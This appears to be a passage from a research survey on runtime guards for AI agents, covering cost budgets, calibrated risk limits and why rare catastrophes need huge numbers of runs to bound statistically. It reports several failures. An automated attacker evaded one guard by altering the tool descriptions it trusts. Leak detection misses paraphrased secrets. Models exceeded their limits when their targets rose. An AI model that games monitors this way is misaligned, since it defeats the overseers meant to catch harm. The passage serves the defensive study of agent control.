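TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mostly to generate the samples. Pan and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless cases on AgentDojo. But this figure equals 100% minus the share of tasks completed, and the same calculation gives 43.3% for an undefended agent. The figure therefore seems to include tasks the agent failed without being stopped, so it doesn't show how often TAS blocks harmless tasks.

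The table of costs is the least data-driven part of TAS. An action starts at 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on its risk tier. The software multiplies this by 0.8 if the action only reads, by 2.2 if it is irreversible, and by a further 1.8 if it has an outside recipient. It then adjusts the result using a language model's opinion. Before that adjustment, a read in the lowest tier costs 0.4, so a budget of 20 allows 50 of them. An irreversible action in the third tier with an outside recipient costs 23.8, more than the whole budget. Pan and colleagues chose the budget and the 95% cutoff by trying several values of each against prompt attacks, one of the attack types they then reported results on.

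### When the past is a poor guide

RATION and CARB depend on future tasks resembling past ones, and *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which also sets its limits on whole runs, states the same assumption explicitly. Even changing the source of the past tasks can affect the results. When Du and colleagues calibrated RATION on requests written by a language model, the share of ASB tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 48%, although the protection hardly changed. A new model, a new tool or a busy season could have a similar effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that evaluations based on historical data can become outdated for agents that deal with other organisations' agents on an open network.

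Attackers deliberately make the assumption false. Du and colleagues let an automated attacker study RATION and refine its messages over up to 200 attempts per task. Its success rate on the telecom tasks reached 15.7%, compared with 6.4% for the original attacks. Every success came from changing tool descriptions, which RATION trusts. Restoring the correct descriptions lowered the rate to 1.2%. Yu and colleagues tested a similar failure by keeping CARB's threshold fixed while removing the evidence that linked private data to outgoing messages. Every leak then got through.

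The agent may also respond to the limit. CARB's replay is accurate only if the gate gives no warning before it stops a run, because a warning could change what the agent does next. RATION gives warnings, so logs from unprotected agents can't show how its agents will behave. If a company recalculates the limits from protected runs, the limits may also rise. Suppose the limit is set at the 95th percentile, which is 10, and 6% of runs continue to 15 after a warning. The recalculated limit will be 15, and some later runs will continue beyond that.

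There is little evidence on how common such adaptation is. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations of agents and found that 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. Ling and colleagues' investment tests suggest caution, since a log of the first ten periods would have contained no violations, but all eight models broke a limit when their targets then rose.

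Finally, somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues' list has five categories: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions and security events. It detects leaks mostly by matching exact copies of marked text, so an agent that paraphrases a secret may cause no recorded harm. Nobody has independently checked the list for errors. TAS relies partly on words such as "delete" and "payment" in the names of tools, and RATION on a language model's judgement of which tools write. If the list omits a kind of harm, more data will make the threshold more precise but no safer against that harm.

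*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Testers keep testing an agent until the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is below a chosen level. They don't need a complete list of failures in advance, but they must be able to recognise a failure when they see one. The method counts each new kind of failure equally, whether it wastes a minute or destroys a company's records.

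### Why a one-in-a-million limit needs a million runs

The left side of CARB's formula can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), even if the gate stops every run. With the 492 runs in Yu and colleagues' calibration sets, the lowest usable α is therefore about 0.2%. A limit of one in a million requires 999,999 logged runs and a threshold that doesn't let any harmful run through.

| Tolerated share of harmful runs | Logged runs needed |
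|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

A company running 1,000 tasks a day would need 2.7 years to collect a million runs. It would probably have changed its model several times by then, so the old runs would no longer be a fair sample of the new model's behaviour. The log must also come from ungated agents. If such an agent caused a catastrophe once in 10,000 runs, a million runs would include about a hundred catastrophes. Nobody could responsibly collect that log except in a simulation, and the guarantee would then apply to the simulated world.

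CARB also accepts losses between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible, so it can take into account how serious each harm was. The minimum still applies, though. If the worst loss is $10 million, 492 runs are too few to support a limit on expected loss below about $20,000 per run.

Rahman and colleagues ran into this minimum at much looser limits. They wanted a 1% limit on violations in credential fields, such as passwords, but had no more than 22 examples in any calibration set. Depending on the model, the lowest limit they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%. They therefore grouped credentials with other high-risk fields. The larger group has enough examples, but its average can again hide failures in the rarest fields.

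A log with no harmful events is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports an outcome with a true probability of 1 in 70 that did not occur once in 256 trials. After n runs without a harmful event, a company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would need about 3 million clean runs to be that confident that the rate is below one in a million. The samples in TAS have the same weakness. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 samples includes the disaster, and M will then look perfectly safe.

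Such rates matter because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen repeatedly with a billion users. The paper estimates rare risks with importance sampling, which uses runs from an altered model that misbehaves more often. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful run, that run gets a weight of one thousandth in the estimate. Methods of this kind can greatly reduce the testing needed. For a probability near 1 in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that one method needs about 100,000 samples and another about 10 million.

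But importance sampling works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original would occasionally wipe a database and the altered one only leaks emails, the estimate will miss the worse risk. Someone also has to recognise which runs are harmful.

For rare catastrophes, a company therefore needs limits that don't depend on estimating a frequency, such as denying the agent permission to delete the customer database or keeping a backup it can't reach. It is much easier to show from past data that a limit is bad than that it is good. If the true rate of catastrophe were one in a million, the chance of seeing any in 10,000 runs would be only 1%, so a single case in a log of that size is strong evidence that the risk is higher.
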